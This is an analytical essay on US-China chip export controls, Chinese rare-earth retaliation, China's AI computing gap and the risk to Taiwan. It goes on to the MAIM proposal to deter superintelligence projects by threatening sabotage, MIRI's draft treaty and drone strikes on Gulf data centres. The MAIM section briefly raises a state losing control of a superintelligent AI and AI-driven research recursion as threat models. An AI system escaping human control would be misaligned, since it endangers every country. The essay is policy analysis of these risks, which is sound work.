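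Nvidia responded to the first export controls by designing slightly weaker chips for China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted those chips in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed an even weaker one, the H20. In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

The official reason for the 2022 controls was that China used advanced chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance. But Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader aim three weeks earlier, saying that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the controls are really about AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 chips, and a leading model might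 need millions by 2030, so a chip shortage should hurt China more each year.

The American controls resemble a preventive attack without the violence, because they are meant to hold back China's capacity whatever it does. China's foreign ministry calls them coercion, but the term does not quite fit. The United States has made no demand that China could meet to have the controls lifted, whereas Iran could get sanctions lifted by limiting enrichment.

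### From gallium to the crisis of October 2025

China had few ways to retaliate with chips, but it dominates the supply of several minerals. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips and military electronics, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). In July 2023 China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. In December 2024 it banned most sales of both metals to the United States, along with antimony and very hard materials such as industrial diamond.

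In April 2025 China turned to rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in cars, aircraft and missiles. China does most of the world's rare-earth refining. It began to require export licences for seven of the metals, and barred exports of goods with military uses to 16 American organisations. The immediate cause this time was President Donald Trump's tariffs, not chip controls. Magnets ran short within weeks, and Ford shut a Chicago car plant for several days in May. The United States stopped sales of chip-design software and jet-engine parts to China. In June the two sides agreed in London to ease these measures.

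On 30 September BIS published the affiliates rule. The United States keeps a list of foreign companies that cannot buy controlled goods without a licence, and some of them had been buying through unlisted subsidiaries. The new rule extended the licence requirement to any company at least half owned by companies on the list.

China replied on 9 October with much larger measures. It put five more rare earths under control and claimed authority over goods made outside China. Under this version of the foreign direct product rule, a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the product's value. The next day Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent and controls on "any and all critical software".

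| Date | Measure | Official reason | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | China requires licences for gallium and germanium | National security | Dutch controls on chip-making machines, three days before |
| December 2024 | China bans most sales of both to the United States | National security | American controls on memory chips, one day before |
| April 2025 | China requires licences for seven rare earths | National security | American tariffs, two days before |
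| September 2025 | American affiliates rule | Evasion through subsidiaries | Trade talks in Madrid, two weeks before |
| 9 October 2025 | China extends its controls to foreign-made goods | National security | Affiliates rule, nine days before |
| 10 October 2025 | Trump threatens a 100% tariff | China's new controls | China's new controls, one day before |

The dates suggest that China was retaliating even when it cited only national security. On 12 October its commerce ministry linked the rules to American actions, complaining that the United States had introduced a string of restrictions since the Madrid talks. Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, rejected this and called the Chinese rules a "power grab" over world supply chains. Officials could hardly have drafted such detailed rules in nine days, so China had probably prepared them earlier and used the affiliates rule as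 the occasion to issue them.

### The truce and the new rule of November 2026

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and agreed to suspend the newest measures for a year. The United States suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November (Federal Register, 2025) and cut a tariff. China suspended its October controls and its ban on gallium and the other materials. The United States kept its older limits on advanced chips, and China kept its April 2025 licensing rules and its ban on selling goods with military uses to American military users (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

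Trump then loosened the chip limits. His administration blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. But Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended that month, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, and Chinese officials soon discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the government received a quarter of the revenue. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing the presumption of refusal with a review of each case. The rule limits shipments of each product to China to half the volume sold for use in the United States, and forbids sellers to divert factory capacity from American customers. According to press reports in January, Chinese customs officers at first had orders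 to keep the H200 out, and Beijing then let a few large companies buy it.

In early November 2026 both sides renewed the truce for only two months. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) reports that the United States extended its suspension of the affiliates rule to 10 January 2027. China kept its wider rare-earth controls on hold, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and also kept its measures against the 16 American organisations suspended. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) adds that the extensions followed a video call between the two sides' trade negotiators.

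On 16 November the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule on renting chips. Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's chips had been using them in data centres abroad. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is 12 million units of processing performance, equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022, a very small number for AI. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because BIS feared that chips would reach China through them.

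The stakes for China are high. The Straits Times cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting it abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips.

No new Chinese measure had provoked the rule. BIS (2026) said its purpose was to stop companies from using remote access to get round existing limits. American politics affected the timing. Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned in a scandal involving a suspected Chinese spy. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) says the scandal had heightened concern about rented chips. Huang, a leading advocate of selling chips to China, has since returned, after lobbying by Trump.

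Beijing condemned the rule but took little action. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes a promise of countermeasures if Washington persisted. China could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the gallium ban end on 27 November. People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that it instead extended the suspension to 27 January 2027.

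The Straits Times gives several reasons for this restraint: Xi wants calm before a party congress in 2027, he expects to settle disputes with Trump personally, and the two governments had opened a dialogue on AI. Zhao Minghao, a scholar at Fudan University, said China was keeping the chip dispute apart from the trade truce while retaining "a re-escalation switch". China may soon have to decide whether to escalate again, because most of the truce expires on 10 January, the gallium suspension ends on 27 January, and the 90 days for existing data centres run out in mid-February.

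### Whether this was a threat spiral or hard bargaining

The events of autumn 2025 began like a threat spiral. BIS presented the affiliates rule as a way to close a loophole, but China treated it as a hostile act during negotiations. China called its own rules defensive, but Trump said they surprised him and answered with a bigger threat. The affiliates rule looks like inadvertent escalation, since Washington seems not to have known how much it would matter to Beijing.

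But the two governments then traded away their newest measures in three weeks, which the spiral model does not predict. If fear had been driving both, each should have read the other's threat as proof of hostility and gone further. China had set most of its October rules to begin on 8 November or 1 December, and Trump had set his tariff for 1 November, which left time to talk. Both sides used these measures to bargain, which was practical because they were announced in advance and easy to suspend.

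Beijing's reading of the November 2026 rule also differs from what Jervis would expect in a spiral, because he found that governments tend to see a rival's actions as more centrally planned than they are. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that American agencies have "different practices" and that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. This was a generous reading, because BIS had said that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule. China apparently preferred an explanation that let it avoid retaliating.

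The contest over AI is harder to settle through negotiation. The United States wants a lead because it fears what China could do with advanced AI, and China wants its own chips because it fears dependence on the United States. Better communication would not remove this security dilemma. The truce dealt with tariffs, minerals and subsidiaries but left it unresolved.

### How mutual dependence restrained both sides

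The 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains where this kind of power comes from. World trade and finance run through networks in which a few points carry most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over such a point can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). The article's main examples are American power over international payments and the internet. The American chip controls use a chokepoint in chip design and manufacturing equipment, and China's controls use one in refined minerals.

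When two countries each control supplies the other needs, cutting off the other means being cut off in return. The Straits Times credits Chinese mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down in 2025. China also had reasons to stop escalating, because it still needed American software, aircraft parts and customers. Japan could not threaten the American economy in this way in 1941, so the United States could tighten its embargo with little immediate harm to itself.

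China's restrictions on magnets do damage faster than American restrictions on chips. A car factory without magnets stops within weeks, while an AI company without new chips can keep using its old ones and falls behind slowly. This gave China an advantage in a short confrontation, and may explain why it could get the United States to back down quickly on the affiliates rule but not to end the chip controls.

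Both sides are also trying to reduce their dependence on each other. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and China has been building a chip industry for more than a decade. A chokepoint gives less leverage as the target finds other suppliers, so the restraint could weaken within years, perhaps unevenly. If the United States secured its own magnets before China could make enough advanced chips, Washington would have less to fear from the next confrontation, and Beijing might prefer to have that confrontation sooner. Copeland argues that trade keeps the peace only while governments expect it to last. On that view, the change from a one-year truce to two-month extensions is a bad sign.

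### How far behind China is in computing power

By late 2026 the controls had left China with far less computing power for AI than the United States. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI development, studied a site in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). They counted the cooling units on each building in satellite images and estimated how much heat the units could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably there.

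Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger had about 113,000 Huawei chips in operation, equal on paper to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, though the likely range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. That gave it about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* has since raised its estimate for the American site to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which lowers Horinger's share to between 5 and 6 per cent. Of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined, only two seemed likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger in early 2028, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now.

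Production figures show a similar gap, which suggests that the difference between the two sites does not arise only because China spreads its chips more widely. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. In computing power, Huawei's output equals 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and Nvidia's equals 23 million, so Huawei's total is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, and China can buy or rent some foreign ones, so comparing Huawei with Nvidia does not fully measure the gap between the two countries. But the figures also leave out Nvidia's better software, which makes its advantage larger in practice.

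### The case that the controls preserve a lead

Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's difficulty to the controls. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory. It stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory in 2024 and 2025, and about a third of the chips it makes in 2026 depend on that stock or on newly smuggled memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out that year. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China produced for it, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

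Better memory would not solve China's problem with transistor density. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) concludes that Huawei will improve a great deal by 2030 but is unlikely to catch up. Huawei plans to make up the difference by stacking circuits on top of each other, but its first AI chip built this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

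CFR, an American research institute, argues on similar grounds against selling the H200. It estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That is plausible, since they would have more than three times the raw processing power of everything Huawei will make in 2026. But CFR overstates the gap when it adds that Huawei would still make less than half as much as Nvidia even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. On Epoch AI's figures, a 26-fold increase on Huawei's 2026 production would equal Nvidia's production that year.

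### The case that the controls speed up substitution

The opposite argument is that the controls gave Chinese chip makers the customers they lacked. Before 2022 a Chinese AI company had little reason to choose Huawei, because Nvidia's chips were faster and almost all AI software ran on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Epoch AI describes the Chinese alternatives as poorly documented and prone to bugs, and expects developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them. Developers who can't get Western chips have to make the domestic ones work. By September 2026 Chinese demand was so strong that Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

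On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, already handles substantial live traffic. Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, explains that companies using Huawei's chips previously had to spend a long time adapting software written for Nvidia's. They can now start from DeepSeek's working code.

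China has made less progress in training new models than in running finished ones. Training is harder because it requires thousands of chips at once for weeks or months. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips are only beginning to be used for training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim is true, China can train large models without Nvidia, though probably at a higher cost.

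Chinese government policy also drives substitution. The government set up a large state fund for chips in 2014 and made self-sufficiency an official goal in 2015. Its resistance to the H20, and at first to the H200, shows that it will give up some computing power now to protect domestic chip makers. Selling China more American chips might therefore slow substitution less than Nvidia hopes. But the controls turned a government policy into a commercial necessity, much as the bombing of Osirak made Saddam Hussein's existing nuclear ambition more urgent.

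Both arguments can be right over different periods. The controls probably deny China much of the computing power it would otherwise have in the late 2020s, and probably bring forward the day when it no longer needs American chips. People who think the next few years of AI will be decisive tend to care more about the first effect, while those who expect a contest lasting decades worry about the second. The effect of the controls also depends on how far computing power translates into better AI. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year while the United States kept its lead in total computing power. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind, a much smaller gap than the one in chips.

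### Chips and the cost of attacking Taiwan

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips there, and people on the island speak of a "silicon shield", the idea that Beijing has a reason not to start a war because it would cut off chips that China's industry needs.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, has argued that chip controls weaken this shield. If China cannot buy TSMC's best chips, it loses less if a war destroys TSMC's factories, while the United States loses its main supply. If leaders come to believe that AI will decide the balance of power, destroying the factories might look attractive to Beijing. Thompson would rather let China buy advanced chips but not the machines to make them, so that it stays dependent on Taiwan.

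Epoch AI puts Nvidia's annual production at the equivalent of 23 million H100 chips, made largely in Taiwan. Huawei also used logic chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC until recently, but Epoch AI expects it to have used up its stock by the end of 2026. After that, a halt to chipmaking in Taiwan would stop most of Nvidia's production but little of Huawei's.

The American controls cover only a small part of what China buys. China still imports large numbers of Taiwanese chips for phones, computers and cars, many of which it exports. Chinese AI companies also rent Nvidia chips abroad. TSMC makes those chips, so the companies depend on it even when they cannot import its best products. A rule of November 2026 would end much of this renting if strictly enforced, which would reduce their dependence on TSMC.

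Others doubt that chips matter much to China's decision on whether to invade Taiwan. China's claim to the island is far older than TSMC, and an invasion could mean war with the United States and the loss of much of China's foreign trade. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would cost China about a sixth of its annual output. Access to the best AI chips is minor by comparison. Selling China more of them would also strengthen its armed forces, and any deterrent effect would last only until China's own chip industry caught up.

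Destroying the factories would stop the American lead from growing but would not erase it. Colossus 2 alone has more computing power than all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. At its 2026 rate, Huawei would need 26 years to equal what Nvidia makes that year. China could start to reduce the lead, but only over a long period, and it would be at war in the meantime.

The bargaining model suggests a second danger, which Thompson's remedy might also reduce. Controls can leave China with less to lose in a war, as Thompson says, but they can also give Chinese leaders a reason to act sooner if they believe they are falling behind for good. As Huawei's chips become better substitutes for foreign ones, China would lose less if Taiwan's factories were destroyed, but it would also have less reason to hurry. Huawei wants people to think that time is on China's side. One of its executives said in 2025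 that Chinese chip makers had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs. Epoch AI's figures contradict this, but if China's leaders believe it, they have less reason to think they must act soon.

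## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

American chip controls slow China's AI programme without any threat of force. A much more drastic proposal came in March 2025 from three Americans: Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued that states would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to dominance through AI, and that governments should turn these threats into a stable system of deterrence. It called this system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

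### The argument and the ladder

The argument begins with the claim that a state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons faster than anyone could copy them, and might even find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the AI, it would endanger every country, including its allies. Rivals would therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeded or failed. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully, which is an extreme case of the commitment problem.

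The main danger the proposal addresses is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of AI research and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then become a huge gap in ability. Hendrycks and Khoja note that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

Critics doubt that the gap would become so large. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) points out that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and could probably steal models it could not build. It adds that China could protect its nuclear forces well enough to be able to retaliate. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) predicts that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment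 would let one state take control. The disagreement depends largely on how fast fully automated research would go, which nobody knows. But states could start threatening each other even if the critics are right, because leaders act on what they believe.

The threats would form an escalation ladder, which David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes in *Refining MAIM* (2025). After espionage, the ladder rises from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker show that it is serious without starting a war.

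The proposal also includes measures to keep the standoff stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they could not tolerate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid defences heavy enough to alarm rivals. Inspections would help governments distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs a chatbot for the public.

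Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* separates two claims that the original paper makes together. One is a forecast that rivals will use sabotage, or the threat of it, to prevent a bid for dominance. The other is a recommendation that governments try to make this situation more likely and more stable. Someone could accept the forecast and still think the United States should do everything it can to avoid such a standoff.

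### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

In nuclear deterrence, each side lets the other keep its weapons but threatens devastating retaliation if attacked. If deterrence works, neither side carries out the threat. Under MAIM, a state disables a rival's AI project before the rival can use the results, rather than waiting for an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and object to critics who judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. The victim of a nuclear attack must know whom to strike back at, for example, but the prospect of untraceable sabotage can still discourage a project. They compare the idea with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and call it "preemption", though it is prevention in the terms used here.

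Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. It depends on first strikes remaining possible, whereas peace between the superpowers depended on neither being able to strike first without suffering retaliation.

A preventive threat is also harder to manage. The state has to act early, when its evidence is incomplete, and it may have to act repeatedly because its rival can restart the project. A risk of war that looks acceptable for one attack may not be acceptable for a whole campaign. As an invented example, suppose each act of sabotage delays a project by three months and carries the same 2 per cent chance of starting a war. Holding the project back for five years would take 20 attacks, with about a 33 per cent chance that at least one of them would start a war.

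The comparison with Iran has also become less reassuring. Hendrycks and Khoja made it in September 2025, when the twelve-day war seemed to be over. Five months later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The second attack had much wider aims, so it is not a fair test of MAIM. But the first attack had not settled the dispute, and a state that sabotaged an AI project would be in the same position if its rival started again.

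### Whether rivals can see enough

A state can sensibly threaten sabotage only if it knows how far its rival has got. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes four problems with finding this out. Outsiders can see data centres and count chips, but they cannot easily see better algorithms. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than the leading American ones. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to interpret it. The work happens in many laboratories on many sites, which gives spies too much to watch. Finally, spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its technology, so the monitoring itself may raise tensions.

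Arnold worries about two kinds of error. A government might see its rival buying large numbers of chips, mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for a bid for dominance, and attack needlessly. Or it might miss a real bid. False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that one in 20 large projects is a real bid for dominance, and that analysts identify nine in ten real bids but also raise the alarm over one in ten harmless projects. Among 1,000 projects, there would be 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false.

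A government that thinks it would be fatal to miss a rival's real bid for AI dominance may attack even when it is unsure the bid is real. The rival knows this and has a reason to strike first, so the risk of a preventive attack could become a risk of a pre-emptive one.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that poor information would push frightened governments towards early attacks in any case, and that the inspections they propose would improve that information. They are right that governments could panic without MAIM, but MIRI's Abecassis points out that the plan is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to give a state the leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections the state cannot tell when to carry out the threat. To avoid this problem, it would have to threaten something other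 than the dangerous project, which could mean a broader attack.

Iran's case is discouraging here too, since it shut inspectors out of the bombed sites after the strikes of June 2025.

### Where the line lies

Even with perfect information, a government would have to decide what to attack. AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney call the result a "salami slicing problem", in which the leading state advances a little at a time and no single step seems worth a war.

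Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the line is an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without people. They think sabotage would then be clearly justified. MIRI's Abecassis thinks this line is hard to pinpoint and comes late. AI takes over research gradually, so there may be no obvious day on which it becomes fully automated. A model that is good at programming will also be useful for AI research, whatever its makers intended, and they often cannot predict how capable it will be. If progress were very fast, rivals might have only days or weeks to respond once automated research was under way.

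Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the limit. Laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" still influence what people do. If talks fail to make the limits clear, early and mild sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far.

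The comparison with infrastructure is imperfect because a government that shuts down another country's power grid knows it is attacking, even if it cannot predict the response, whereas a company automating its research may not know it is approaching another government's limit. Inadvertent escalation starts this way. China's signals in 1950 were meant to prevent this kind of mistake, but the United States missed them.

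Secret sabotage like Stuxnet is also a poor warning, because an AI company whose training run fails may look for a bug rather than suspect an attack. The attacker can remove the doubt by admitting the sabotage, but it then loses the deniability that makes the lower rungs of the escalation ladder relatively safe.

### Whether sabotage gains enough time

MIRI's Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project down. Developers watch training closely and can restore an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. An attack on the chips would probably miss many of them. In war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on at a slower pace. He admits that the sample is small.

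A delay might still be valuable if it let a rival catch up. But in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat would deter anyone. If losing the project is the only penalty, a state has little reason to stop, because stopping also means losing the project, while an attack might fail.

The attacker could threaten to do more than delay the project. Deterrence by denial persuades a state that its plan will fail, while deterrence by punishment persuades it that it will suffer even if the plan succeeds. Abecassis thinks MAIM would have to move from denial to punishment to work, because delay is a weak threat against a state that hopes to dominate the world or fears that someone else will. Punishment would require the most severe steps on the escalation ladder, where the risk of war is greatest.

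Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. If rivals mainly threaten to sabotage recursion, developers have a reason to choose slower and safer methods. A state that spends money on protecting its project also has less to spend on research. If it ignores every warning, its rivals learn something about its intentions.

They also see the threats as a path to an agreement, which is their best answer to the RAND objection. A state that stops under an agreement gets something in return, because its rival stops too. This exchange requires the reassurance that many attempts at coercion have lacked. Delaney points out that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, but would be more willing to slow down if China slowed down too.

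### Hardened and scattered projects

A state that fears sabotage can move its data centres underground, spread its training over many sites or tighten its security. Hendrycks and Khoja think these measures would take a long time and put the state at a disadvantage in the race. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

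*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if a state protected its AI projects against everything short of missiles, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of missile attack and become dangerously unstable. A rival that saw this coming would have a reason to act before the defences were complete. Menachem Begin made a similar calculation when he decided to bomb the Osirak reactor before it started up.

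Under MAIM, states would therefore have to leave their projects somewhat exposed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that security would have to be strong enough to keep AI models away from terrorists and other private groups, yet weak enough for foreign governments to observe the projects and interfere with them. Each government would also have to trust its rivals not to exploit this weakness for ordinary commercial or military advantage.

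Some RAND researchers recommend protecting AI projects from attack instead. Mazarr wants the United States to conceal, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, so that nobody could expect to gain from a first strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, and draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

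Resilience would probably be safer than MAIM once it was in place, because a rival would gain little by attacking a project that could survive. The danger is that resilience would take years to build, and during that time a rival could believe it was losing its last chance to intervene. That danger is smaller if neither side is close to superintelligence during those years, which is an argument for starting to build resilience early.

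### When sabotage looks like the start of a war

Fear of retaliation might keep a country from carrying out the sabotage it threatens. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on American soil would be more provocative. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders, knowing this, might ignore Chinese threats. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI sites without using nuclear weapons.

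If an attack came, the target could not be sure it would stop with AI. Robert Johnson had the same worry about bombing China's nuclear plants in 1964. The risk may be greater with data centres, because a single centre can serve companies, armed forces and intelligence agencies. A government that suddenly lost some of them might think its enemy was trying to blind it. Rehman and his colleagues, quoted by Mazarr, feared that constant suspicion would produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

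Hendrycks and Khoja reject the charge that MAIM is aggressive. In their view, the state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor, and rivals that sabotage its project are defending themselves. They also expect attitudes to change once governments understand what superintelligence could do, and argue that mutual assured destruction would have seemed absurd in 1930.

Attitudes may well change, but the target's response depends on its own view of the attack. Israel called its attack on Iran in June 2025 pre-emptive, but Iran still retaliated heavily. An American president who regarded a data centre as a legal business would be unlikely to accept China's destruction of it as self-defence.

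Hendrycks and Khoja make a stronger case when they compare MAIM with a race that has no rules. They suggest that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. If governments will think this way anyway, they would do better to warn each other and begin with limited steps. But if they would otherwise treat AI mainly as an economic contest, a doctrine of sabotage could lead them to see each other's laboratories as targets. In 2026, Mazarr thought that neither Washington nor Beijing yet saw the competition as MAIM would predict.

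### A treaty that permits force

Abecassis suggested in April 2025 that states should draw their lines much earlier, at points they could monitor. In November he and several colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty that does this, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, because they think it could cause human extinction.

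The draft would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them at a monitored site. Inspectors could check these limits more easily than judge whether research had become fully automated, but countries would have to give up far more AI development than under MAIM.

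Article XII of the draft allows "Protective Actions" against any state or group when there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules. These can include cyber operations, chip seizures and military strikes.

| | MAIM | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Where the line is | Fully automated AI research is the main example | Numerical limits on training and unmonitored chips, and a ban on some research |
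| Who decides to act | Each state | Each state, but a council reviews the action |
| What comes before force | Espionage, warnings and talks | Measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies |
| Limits on force | A gradual ladder | Necessary and proportionate, with no regime change or annexation |
| What the target has promised | Nothing | Members promise no reprisals if the action follows the rules |

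A state that uses force must publicly state its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, as soon as security permits. It must stop when those conditions are met. If the council finds that the attack was unnecessary or excessive, it can call for sanctions against the attacker.

Rules like these could make force less provocative. A government that knows the limits is less likely to cross them by mistake, and it has a reason to comply if it knows what would end an attack. The ban on regime change may matter most, since Iran responded far more mildly to the limited American strikes of June 2025 than to the attempt to overthrow its government in 2026.

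But a government that had already broken the treaty to build superintelligence would have little reason to keep its promise not to retaliate. States outside the treaty would never have made that promise, yet Article XII applies to them as well. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and would remain open to attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

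The public statement might also backfire, because it rules out the kind of silence that may have helped Assad ignore the raid on al-Kibar. The statement should help if the target mainly fears further attacks, but do harm if the target's leader mainly fears looking weak.

The draft's procedures for settling disputes may do more to prevent escalation. A state accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can also order an inspection, and the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. However, the council would at first consist only of the United States and China and could order inspections only by consensus, so either country could block inspections of its own sites. Partly for this reason, both would also gather their own intelligence.

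The rules would probably work best against a small country that both powers wanted to stop. Between the United States and China, an agreed limit and regular monitoring could prevent misunderstandings, but permission to use force would add little. The MIRI team itself accepts that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it thinks its security requires.

### Data centres hit in the Gulf

During the 2026 war Iran attacked American-owned data centres, though there is no sign that it was trying to stop a rival from developing superintelligence. On 1 March, the day after the war began, drones hit facilities of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. *Clouds of war* (2026), published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes this as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

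According to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. Fortune (2026) reports that the attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and that water used to fight the fires caused further damage. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that banks were among the customers that lost service.

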